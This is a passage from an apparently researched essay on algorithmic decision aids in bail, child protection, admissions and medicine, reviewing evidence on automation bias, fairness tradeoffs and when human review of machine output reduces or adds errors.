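Records also contain mistakes. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 22,361 bail decisions in Harris County, Texas, and found that short decision rules could reproduce most of each magistrate's decisions. They then read the files for a sample of the decisions that no good rule could explain. Every one involved an error in the data or forms, charges from outside the county, or a detail of the case that the database had no field for. The magistrates were inconsistent, agreeing with each other on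 similar cases only about 55% of the time, but an algorithm working from the same database could not have noticed that an entry was wrong.

Even with perfect records, "fairer" can mean incompatible things. For example, a risk score might be applied to two groups of 100 people, where more people reoffend in group A than in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
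| People the score flags as high risk | 40 | 16 |
| Flagged people who reoffend | 30 (75%) | 12 (75%) |
| Share of reoffenders flagged | 60% | 60% |
| Share of harmless people flagged | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

A flag means the same thing in both groups, since 75% of flagged people reoffend. The score also catches the same share of reoffenders. Yet a harmless person in group A is four times as likely to be flagged as a harmless person in group B. If *p* is the share of a group who reoffend, *v* the share of flagged people who do, and *t* the share of reoffenders flagged, then the share of harmless people flagged is

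*t* × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *p*/(1 − *p*).

If *v* and *t* are the same for both groups but *p* is not, the result must differ between them, unless the score produces no false alarms or no correct detections. The same arithmetic applies to a judge, so an organisation can't avoid the problem by choosing either one, although error rates are easier to check with a written formula.

### Does discretion widen or narrow racial gaps?

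In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers on a child-welfare hotline decide which families to investigate, using an algorithm that scores each child's risk. In 2022 Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues reported that following the algorithm alone would have meant investigating Black children at a rate 20 percentage points higher than the rate for white children. Workers using the algorithm had cut the gap to 9 points.

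The county then sent the researchers corrected data, and they repeated the analysis. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*", give these new figures for the cases in which workers had a choice:

| | Algorithm alone | Workers using the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Black children investigated | 67.9% | 50.2% |
| White children investigated | 50.0% | 43.1% |
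| Gap, in percentage points | 17.9 | 7.1 |
| Accurate decisions, all children | 48.4% | 50.4% |

The gap was still smaller after the correction, but the comparison of accuracy no longer held. The first analysis had found the algorithm alone more accurate than the workers (51.0% versus 46.5%). Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the data can show which was better. Accuracy is also hard to measure here because one of the outcomes the algorithm predicts is foster care placement, and the agency's own decision to investigate can lead to that placement.

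The workers also reduced disparities only slightly compared with their own earlier decisions. Before the county introduced the algorithm, they investigated 50.5% of Black children and 42.7% of white children, a gap of 7.8 points. With the algorithm, the gap was 7.1 points. They mostly kept the algorithm from widening the existing gap. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), an earlier study of the same hotline, likewise found that the rate fell only slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children. A smaller gap isn't necessarily fairer, since fairness depends on how much danger the children were in.

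In Kentucky, judges became more lenient overall when an algorithm gave them a recommendation. But according to Lee and colleagues' summary of Albright's research, they were more likely to override a lenient recommendation and impose harsher conditions when the defendant was Black than when a comparable defendant was white. In Virginia, Black defendants also tended to get longer sentences when judges departed from the algorithm's advice.

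Both results make sense if an override reflects what the professional cares about. Grimon and Mills describe the child-welfare workers in their experiment, which is covered next, as sensitive to culture and keen on equality. Bail judges vary. About a third of those Angelova and colleagues studied produced smaller racial gaps than the algorithm did among equally risky defendants, and the more accurate judges also tended to be fairer. So a court may not have to choose between accuracy and fairness when deciding whose overrides to trust.

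### An experiment in child protection

The best evidence on outcomes for the people affected comes from a 17-month trial covering 4,681 children in a Colorado county. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) randomly varied whether teams of social workers could see a risk score when deciding which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The score, from 1 to 20, was based mostly on a family's history with the agency and predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years. Its AUC was 0.76, slightly higher than that of most bail tools. The researchers then checked statewide hospital records.

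Children whose social workers could see the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.068). A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment also fell significantly (p = 0.046). The agency did not carry out more investigations to achieve this.

The teams didn't investigate high-scoring children any more often than before, but they got better at picking out children in danger for other reasons. In the group with scores, children the teams decided not to investigate later had fewer signs of harm, and investigators who visited a family were more likely to find an injury. The score may have helped by summing up the family's past, because teams that had it wrote more in their notes about who had custody, the other children in the home and what had changed recently.

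Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the algorithm had decided alone, with the 30% of children with the highest scores being investigated. They could not test this directly, because state law requires an investigation in some cases whatever the score. If workers had investigated a child the algorithm would not have selected, Grimon and Mills assumed that skipping the investigation would have done no harm, which favours the algorithm. If only the algorithm would have selected a child, they tried a range of values for the benefit of investigating. Under realistic assumptions, social workers with the score did slightly better than the algorithm alone, but the difference was not statistically significant.

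The evidence on harm therefore doesn't fully support the abstract's claim that people and algorithm together "would outperform algorithmic automation". The evidence on fairness supports it better. Relying on the algorithm alone would have led to investigations of more Hispanic children and more children from poor families, with no sign that this would have protected them better. Workers were far more likely to investigate low-risk Black children than other low-risk children when they didn't have the score, but this gap almost disappeared when they did. Only 170 children in the trial were Black, so this last result needs repeating elsewhere.

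Part of the problem here was again that the algorithm predicted which children were likely to end up in foster care, while the workers had to decide which children a visit would help. A family that investigators visited last month may have a very high score but gain little from another visit.

Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, studied a programme at Georgia State University in which software flagged struggling students and college advisers decided how to respond. They estimate that about two in three of the advisers' actions plausibly drew on facts the software lacked, such as money trouble or a change of career plans. Their statistical test can show that a pattern is consistent with expertise but cannot prove expertise. Still, students in the programme were 7 percentage points more likely to graduate, and replacing the advisers with the software would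 have left nobody to act on its warnings.

### When accuracy is not the only purpose

Bail suits this kind of research because the law gives judges a narrow task. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again, so better predictions of that risk make for better decisions. When sentencing, judges must also consider what the offender deserves and whether the punishment will deter others, so a sentence that doesn't match the risk score is not necessarily a mistake.

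Virginia has given judges risk scores for sentencing since the early 2000s. Lee and colleagues describe research by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac which found that judges there were lenient towards young defendants despite their high scores. Young people score highly because they are more likely to reoffend, but many people think they are less to blame for their crimes. A study that measured only reoffending would count this leniency as an error, even though the judges may have known the risk and accepted it.

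In university admissions, there may not even be a right answer to predict. Officers at the university that Lee and colleagues studied are trying to put together a whole class, with several competing aims. The researchers randomly varied which of their two models' scores the officers saw for 19,545 applications, and a more favourable score made no meaningful difference to an applicant's chances. We cannot tell whether the officers were right to pay so little attention to the scores, because the models predicted only whom the university would have admitted in the past.

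Professionals can also use this argument as an excuse, since almost any bad decision might serve some purpose that nobody has measured. Angelova and colleagues tested whether the weaker judges were concentrating on violent crime, the offences that cost society most, or treating racial groups equally. None of these aims explained the judges' results, and when the researchers weighted offences by their cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

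A formula can sometimes serve several purposes without a human judge. A legislature that wants mercy for the young could have the formula subtract points for youth. It would then have to decide how much extra crime to accept in return, a tradeoff judges now make case by case without having to quantify it.

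## How often do professionals follow wrong advice from a machine?

A hospital or court that keeps a professional alongside an algorithm relies on that person to notice when the algorithm is wrong. In experiments with planted mistakes, professionals have accepted between a third and four-fifths of them. The few studies of real work suggest that people defer less there, though those studies could easily miss some deference. Results also vary because researchers count different things, so a rate of 7% in one experiment can represent more answers made wrong by the advice than a rate of 35% in another.

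### Two measures of reliance

Someone who gives a wrong answer after bad advice might have got the question wrong anyway. Some researchers therefore ask for an answer first, then show the machine's advice and let the person change their mind. They can then calculate two rates. Relative AI reliance is the share of people's wrong first answers that they correct when the machine is right. Relative self-reliance is the share of their correct first answers that they keep when the machine is wrong. An ideal user would score 100% on both. Someone who always copied the machine would score 100% on AI reliance and 0% on self-reliance, and someone who always ignored it would score the reverse.

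Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, calculated both rates for 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw what an AI system called CORA had chosen, along with the passages it cited from guidelines and a textbook, and judged whether each passage supported CORA's choice. They could then keep or change their own answer. The published figures imply this breakdown of the 736 decisions:

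| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right at first | 473 decisions, 467 still right at the end | 48 decisions, 31 still right at the end |
| Physician wrong at first | 171 decisions, 110 right at the end | 44 decisions, none right at the end |

When only CORA was right, physicians corrected themselves 110 times out of 171, a relative AI reliance of 64%. When only the physician was right, they kept their answer 31 times out of 48, a relative self-reliance of 65%, so they did not follow CORA blindly. They gave up the other 17 right answers after seeing wrong advice.

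No control group of physicians reconsidered their answers without seeing advice, so a second look might explain some of the corrections. It probably doesn't explain many, because on the 44 decisions where the physician's first answer and CORA's advice were both wrong, nobody found the right answer on the second attempt.

Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, which says little about how well the physicians resisted bad advice. Let *x* be the share of decisions on which only the machine is right, *y* the share on which only the person is right, *A* relative AI reliance and *S* relative self-reliance. Advice then changes accuracy by roughly

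*xA* − *y*(1 − *S*).

Here *x* was 23.2% and *y* was 6.5%, so the physicians gained 14.9 percentage points from good advice and lost 2.3 to bad advice. They also dropped six right answers that matched CORA's, so the net gain was 11.8 points. Because CORA was seldom wrong when the physician was right, the physicians' poor resistance to bad advice did little harm. Even if they had given up all 48 of the right answers that differed from CORA's, their accuracy would have risen to about 78%. If they had copied CORA every time, it would have been 87.5%.

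The 7% that Rosbach and colleagues report for pathology experts is a share of all assisted readings, including those on which the AI was right. Their 28 experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then did so again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the level that direct DNA sequencing requires. In 38 of the 560 assisted readings, an expert who had been right without the AI followed its wrong advice to the wrong side of 25%. As a share of all assisted readings, the dermatology figure is 17 of 736, or 2.3%.

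The pathology experts moved their estimates across the cutoff to agree with the AI 67 times, 38 times for the worse and 29 for the better, although their estimates came closer to the truth on average. The AI made substantial errors on about half the images, which helps explain why more of these changes were for the worse. Some of the changes may have had nothing to do with the AI, because an expert who says 24% the first time may well say 27% two weeks later.

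### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

In the dermatology study, citations may have helped a physician catch the machine's mistakes only when the physician thought the cited passage did not support the answer.

| | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician corrected own error | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong, physician kept right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

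Physicians gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases when the wrong advice came with a citation that appeared to support it. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage about the right disease or drug can look like proof even if it lacks the fact that would settle the question. Such a passage could do more harm than no citation, because the physician thinks they have checked the advice.

Deferring to CORA when a citation seemed to support its answer was still a fairly good policy for the physicians. Among the disagreements in which either CORA or the physician was right, CORA was right in 121 of 144 (84%) when a citation seemed supportive and in 50 of 75 (67%) when none did. But once physicians had accepted a citation, they deferred to wrong answers nearly as often as to right ones (65% against 77%).

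These figures show only an association. The researchers did not vary the citations at random, and a physician who had begun to doubt their own answer may have read the passage more generously. The groups are also small. With 23 decisions, the true share of right answers that physicians would keep could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 53%.

### Lost help and added harm

Many experiments compare people who receive wrong advice with people who receive right advice. Readers can easily mistake the difference between them for the harm that wrong advice does.

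*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians in it had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. Half saw the recommendations as the model had written them. For the other half, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

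Physicians who received the altered advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the original advice scored 84.9%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. The errors affected only half the cases, so if the two groups did equally well on the other half, the difference on the affected cases would be about 28 points.

Nobody in the trial worked without advice, so we can't tell how much of the 14-point difference came from the harm of altered advice and how much from the missed benefit of good advice. If physicians would have scored 80% alone, good advice added about 5 points and altered advice took away about 9. If they would have scored 72% alone, altered advice did no harm on average, and the whole difference came from the good advice that one group didn't get.

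The trial is also weak evidence about training. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that every participant had taken the course. The training evidently didn't prevent the effect, but it may have reduced it.

The usual benchmark for experts is a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. They believed that the suggested ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Sánchez gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

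| | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drops are very large, but they again combine the loss of the machine's help with the harm done by its wrong advice. The 30% error rate was also far higher than that of screening software in use, and no patient depended on the readings.

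Other experiments also measured how professionals performed without AI, and they suggest that much of the harm is real. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers each read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. The readers made more errors of omission with the AI: their median detection rate for cancers that it missed was 39%, compared with 71% when they read alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice made diagnoses significantly less accurate than they were without AI.

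In a pilot study from October 2026, *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses gave 59 nurses and 9 physicians 21 short cases, each with an AI recommendation to accept or reject. Eleven of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted 84% of the right recommendations and 50% of the wrong ones. They seemed to half-notice the errors, since they trusted the wrong recommendations about 0.8 points less on a 7-point scale, but lower trust often wasn't enough to make participants reject the advice.

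The participants did not diagnose the cases before seeing the advice, so Choudhury and colleagues cannot say how many of those who accepted wrong advice would have been right without it. Accepting a recommendation may have been a reasonable guess for a nurse who had no view of her own.

### Failing to learn from patients

A professional may use the same faulty system every day and see how the cases turn out. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians would learn from such experience that an AI was wrong.

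In the first experiment, 105 physicians treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as barely sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug was useless, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it.

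At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it.

| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Barely sensitive" patients | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share given the drug | 89% | 56% | |
| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: share given the drug | 78% | 37% | |
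| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, physicians treated about ten fewer of the 30 patients falsely labeled "barely sensitive" than of the others. Half of those who took the drug recovered because of it, so about five fewer of the mislabeled patients would have recovered.

Following the labels also kept physicians from seeing evidence that the labels were wrong. To discover that a drug does nothing, a physician has to leave some patients untreated and watch them recover. In the second experiment, the average physician left only six or seven of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated. Physicians left an average of 19 of the "barely sensitive" patients untreated, enough to notice that most recovered anyway, but still rated the useless drug at 47.

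Vinas and colleagues accept that some of this deference may have been sensible. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, nobody had told them that the classification was untested, and doctors learn to follow protocols unless they have a strong reason not to. The experiment also does not show that the AI label mattered, since no physician saw the same classification from a human. The researchers had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public without attributing the labels to an AI, so people may just find it hard to unlearn a category they have been given.

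### What makes people defer

People defer more when advice is hard to check. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers, who were not professionals, to check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The workers caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required them to apply the rules for what counts as a company's emissions.

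Workers don't always defer to the machine on difficult questions, though. About 79% of them rejected one suggestion that was correct for a technical reason few of them knew. Some of what looks like automation bias may therefore be a lack of knowledge, which leads workers to reject correct advice as well as accept wrong advice.

Sánchez thinks the effort of checking AI advice may explain why AI has helped doctors more with images than with open-ended diagnosis. A radiologist can look at the spot the software has marked, but a physician checking a proposed diagnosis has to redo much of the reasoning. None of the trials in the review tested this explanation directly.

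Requiring people to supply a correction can also discourage them from rejecting wrong advice. Beck and colleagues required half their workers to enter the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's. These workers let more errors through but rejected fewer correct suggestions, and their overall accuracy was no worse (68%, against 66% for the others). A small bonus for the most accurate tenth made no difference, so lack of effort may not have been the main problem.

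Experience helps, but not enough. The very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment got more than half the mammograms wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Rosbach and colleagues measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far pathology experts moved towards the AI's estimate. An expert whose own estimate was 20% and who settled on 30% after seeing the AI's estimate of 40% would score 0.5. The average score was 0.51. It fell by about 0.06 with each step up in experience, such as from 5–10 years to 10–15, and was also lower among experts who had felt surer of their own estimates. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found people from the United States Military Academy less prone to automation bias than the general public.

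Studies conflict on whether time pressure makes people rely more on automation. Rosbach and colleagues gave their experts a ten-second countdown for half the images. The experts relied on the AI a little more under the countdown (0.54 against 0.48), but they abandoned a right answer for wrong advice in 19 of 280 readings both with and without it. The resulting errors were larger under the countdown, averaging 28 percentage points from the truth instead of 19, though with only 19 cases in each group that difference could be partly luck. One of two earlier studies they cite found that people relied on automation more when short of time, and the other found that they relied on it less. A countdown also may not reproduce the pressure in a hospital well, because that pressure comes from the number of cases still waiting.

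A favourable attitude to AI may make people worse at catching its errors. About 1,230 of Beck's workers answered questions about their attitudes to AI a week before the task, and the sceptics among them missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall. In the first experiment by Vinas and colleagues, neither the 105 physicians' attitudes to AI nor a belief that this particular AI was reliable made a significant difference to how they treated patients. That experiment was much smaller, and the physicians reported their attitudes after the task.

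Scepticism is also more useful when the machine is often wrong. Beck and colleagues scored their workers on seven suggestions, four of which were wrong. The sceptics rejected more of the correct suggestions too, so with a system that was wrong only once in 50 cases, their scepticism could easily cause more mistakes than it prevented.

It isn't clear that people defer to wrong advice because a machine gave it. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same incorrect advice harmed physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. Staff might be just as willing to follow a mistake if their organisation replaced the software with a senior colleague.

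### Professionals who don't follow the machine

Professionals also ignore good advice. Goh and colleagues gave 50 American physicians difficult written cases and let half of them use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. According to Sánchez, the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians can't have copied its answers much, either because they dismissed its suggestions or because they didn't know how to get good ones.

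*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, also found both overreliance and distrust. Ten studies described overreliance or a related bias, while others reported doctors who dismissed alerts or lost trust after a single error. The proportion of ten in 57 doesn't show how common overreliance is, because many of the studies didn't examine it.

The best evidence from real work comes from a software fault on the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County. Some facts about families reached the scoring model as zeros, so workers deciding whether to investigate saw some scores that were too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* compares the scores they saw with the ones the model should have given. Workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

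Most of those errors were mild, and the workers had a good chance of catching them. They had heard the call and could look up the family's records, including the facts that the model had lost, so they could see that a score didn't fit the family without knowing about the fault. But in a laboratory experiment by Sele and Chugunova, which Lee and colleagues cite, people supervising an algorithm were less likely to step in on its least accurate recommendations.

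*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs that specialists in two Chinese hospitals were copying a chatbot's reports. The chatbot interviewed patients before their appointments and wrote the specialist a report with a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. The trial covered 111 specialists and 2,069 patients, some of whom did not use the chatbot. The researchers trained a classifier to tell from the doctors' notes which patients had used it. The classifier did little better than guessing, and the researchers concluded that doctors were not simply adopting what the AI had written.

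I think this is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the AI and the doctor would usually reach the same diagnosis, a doctor who copied the AI would write much the same notes as one who didn't. The reports agreed with the notes on about two-thirds of diagnoses and contradicted them in under 6% of cases. In the rest, the doctor had written nothing. If doctors had accepted a wrong diagnosis for a few patients, it would barely affect a comparison of all the notes. Tao and colleagues planted no errors, as they could hardly have done with real patients, so the trial cannot show how often doctors rejected wrong advice.

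The university admissions officers described earlier, who saw one of two models' scores at random, also seemed hard to sway. Among the 14,305 applicants the models disagreed about, Lee and colleagues found that showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Given the margin of error, the true effect could plausibly be as large as one percentage point, which would improve an applicant's chances by about a quarter, since only about 4% of these applicants got in. The experiment rules out the possibility that officers do whatever the score suggests, but not that it influences them slightly.

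An average can also hide that people follow a machine's advice more often about some groups than others. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report three experiments in the Netherlands, each with between 605 and 1,345 participants. They found no general automation bias, as people readily overrode an algorithm when other evidence contradicted it. But in the second experiment, people were more likely to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, which the researchers call selective adherence.

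Participants also followed a human expert selectively, so the machine did not cause this pattern. The third experiment, with civil servants, did not find the pattern. It took place shortly after a national scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits, which the researchers think had made officials more alert to the danger.

Selective adherence could produce discrimination even when the algorithm is even-handed. Suppose it recommends refusing benefits to 100 people in each of two groups, and is wrong about 20 in each. If officials follow its advice, right or wrong, in 90% of cases for one group and 60% for the other, 18 people in the first group and 12 in the second are wrongly refused benefits. An audit of the algorithm would not find this disparity, and the officials could say they had only followed its advice. The Kentucky judges produced a similar disparity by overriding lenient recommendations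 more often for Black defendants.

### Planted errors and real ones

An experiment needs enough errors to measure, so the machine is usually wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. This can make bad advice look more damaging than it is. If *e* is the share of cases on which the machine is wrong, and *r* the share of those on which the person would have been right alone, bad advice spoils this share of all decisions:

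*e* × *r* × (1 − *S*).

Suppose a machine gives wrong advice in 30% of cases, professionals would have decided 80% of those cases correctly on their own, and they follow the wrong advice 60% of the time. The advice then makes about 14 in every 100 decisions wrong that would have been right. If the machine is wrong in only 2% of cases, that falls to about 1 in 100, whether professionals follow the wrong advice 60% or 80% of the time.

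People probably accept wrong advice more often when errors are rare. In Parasuraman and Manzey's account of attention, operators stop checking a system that is nearly always right. In Choudhury and colleagues' study, the AI was wrong more than half the time, and participants learned after every case whether they had decided correctly. They still accepted half the bad advice, and a nurse who had used a reliable system for a year might accept more.

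Asking for an answer before showing the advice may also make people look more independent than they are, because physicians who have just given an answer have a reason to defend it. At work, the machine's output often comes first, and they may never form their own view. Experiments usually don't penalize people for departing from the advice either, so they miss cases where a judge or therapist thinks the machine is wrong but follows it for self-protection.

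Other features of these experiments tend to overstate how often professionals follow wrong advice. A physician with a real patient can ask another question, order a test or talk to a colleague, while the reader of a written case has only the text and the machine's advice. Real mistakes have consequences, which may encourage people to check. Researchers also tend to plant plausible errors, whereas real systems make some errors absurd enough for anyone to spot.

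Real systems can also be much worse than their users realise. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had tested it independently. Sánchez reports that when researchers checked its record on 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. A doctor could correctly dismiss every false alarm and still not discover how many patients the model was missing. Experiments with planted errors test whether a professional can recognise a wrong answer about one patient, but discovering that the whole system is unreliable takes records from thousands of patients, which no individual doctor sees.

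## If human reviewers defer to the machine, should they be removed?

Unless human reviewers disagree with the machine mostly when it is wrong, an organisation could get cheaper, and perhaps better, decisions by letting the machine's output take effect without review. For example, a radiologist who approves everything the software reports adds the expense of a salary without catching any errors, while one who overrules the software when it is right introduces new errors.

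In August 2026 Emanuel and colleagues made this case for medicine in the journal *JAMA*. They say it "seems probable" that AI alone will soon outperform physicians, even those who use AI, at five kinds of mental work, including taking a patient's history, making a diagnosis and choosing tests. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), one of their examples is OpenAI's o3 model, which ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases. Physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of those cases. Emanuel and colleagues make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors.

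Two of the four authors have commercial interests in autonomous care. The case for removing the doctor also depends on whether a doctor who checked o3's answers would make them better or worse. The o3 result doesn't show this, because the doctors in the comparison worked without the model.

### Does a person make a good machine worse?

Emanuel and colleagues also cite the trial described earlier, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), in which GPT-4 alone did far better than physicians who could use it. The comparison somewhat favored GPT-4 alone, because the researchers refined its instructions, while the physicians had to write their own and more than half of them used such tools less than once a month. The researchers also ran GPT-4 alone on the cases only three times, so its lead over physicians without AI could plausibly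 be anywhere from 2 to 30 points.

A follow-up trial used the same cases and scoring but changed how the physician and the model worked together. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 physicians a version of GPT-4 instructed to make its own diagnosis, compare it with the physician's and criticise both.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
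| Physicians without AI | 75% |
| Physician answers first, then sees GPT-4's analysis | 82% |
| GPT-4 answers first, then the physician | 85% |
| GPT-4 alone | 87% |

Physicians in the second trial gained much more from GPT-4 than those in the earlier one. GPT-4 alone still scored higher than physicians using it, but the difference was not statistically significant. A poor set-up therefore probably caused part of the earlier gap, though the physicians in the second trial had also used AI more. But they still did not measurably improve on GPT-4 alone. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, describe a similar result from a 2025 trial on managing patients' treatment, in which GPT-4 improved physicians' scores but physicians using it did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone.

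Pooled medical trials don't settle whether human reviewers should be removed. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten suitable peer-reviewed studies. In the two that measured overall diagnosis and management, language models raised clinicians' scores by about 5 points, but the estimated effect in a new setting ranges from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. In studies that also tested AI alone, clinicians with AI did not consistently beat it.

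In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments from many fields that had each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They reported the results as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.23).

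The result depended heavily on which one was better. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One team of researchers had found both patterns using the same experimental design:

| Share of correct answers | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
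| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. In the bird experiment, the AI got 27% of the pictures wrong and people using it got only 10% wrong, so they must have avoided at least 17 of every 27 mistakes the AI made.

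The same researchers repeated the analysis in October 2026 using only experiments with generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). The new analysis covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a score for the AI alone, so the second figure rests on much less evidence than the first. AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage.

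Comparing a human-AI combination with whichever performs better alone slightly favours the better performer, because luck partly determines which one does better in an experiment. An organisation also has to know beforehand whether its staff or its software is better. But the combination's losses are too large and consistent to be luck alone.

These experiments may still underestimate what a reviewer contributes at work. BMJ Digital Health & AI's *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) compares the medical studies with licensing exams, which test reasoning separately from the rest of a doctor's practice. When the physician and the model read the same written case, the physician has no private information to add. Social workers in the Colorado child-protection trial did have such information, and Grimon and Mills estimated that social workers using the score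 did at least as well as the score would have alone. But most of these experiments used AI models that are now several generations old, and a better model leaves a reviewer less to correct.

### When does review reduce errors?

A little arithmetic shows how good a reviewer has to be. Suppose the machine gets a share *e* of cases wrong. The reviewer corrects a share *c* of those errors, but also spoils a share *f* of the answers that were right. The uncorrected errors make up *e*(1 − *c*) of all cases and the spoiled answers make up (1 − *e*)*f*, so the error rate after review is

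*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

Without review it would be *e*. Review therefore reduces errors only when

*ec* > (1 − *e*)*f*.

When a machine is usually right, a reviewer has few errors to correct and many right answers to change by mistake. For example, a reviewer who corrects 40% of the machine's errors and wrongly changes only 3% of its right answers would still lower overall accuracy if the machine were right more than about 93% of the time.

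| Per 1,000 cases | Machine wrong in 10% of cases | Machine wrong in 2% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's errors | 100 | 20 |
| Errors the reviewer corrects | 40 | 8 |
| Right answers the reviewer spoils | 27 | 29 |
| Errors after review | 87 | 41 |

Review cuts the weaker machine's error rate from 10% to 8.7% but raises the better machine's from 2% to 4.1%, even though the reviewer is equally skilled in both cases. With these values of *c* and *f*, review adds more errors than it removes once the machine is wrong in fewer than about 7% of cases.

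With the better machine, the reviewer introduces about 3.7 errors for every one they correct, so review is worthwhile only if the corrected errors are on average at least 3.7 times as harmful as the new ones. A hospital might accept that if its reviewers mostly corrected missed cancers and the errors they introduced were mostly unnecessary follow-up appointments. It would also have to pay the reviewers. With the weaker machine, 1,000 reviews prevent 13 errors, so at £10 per review the hospital would pay about £770 for each error prevented.

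Two of the experiments described earlier reported enough detail to apply the test, although their participants made their own decisions with advice instead of reviewing finished ones.

| | Machine wrong (*e*) | Machine's errors avoided (*c*) | Right answers spoiled (*f*) | Highest *f* at which people still help | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students in the 1999 flight simulation | 12% | 47% | 5.6% | 6.4% | 11.3% |
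| Physicians answering dermatology questions | 12.5% | 34% | 10.4% | 4.8% | 17.4% |

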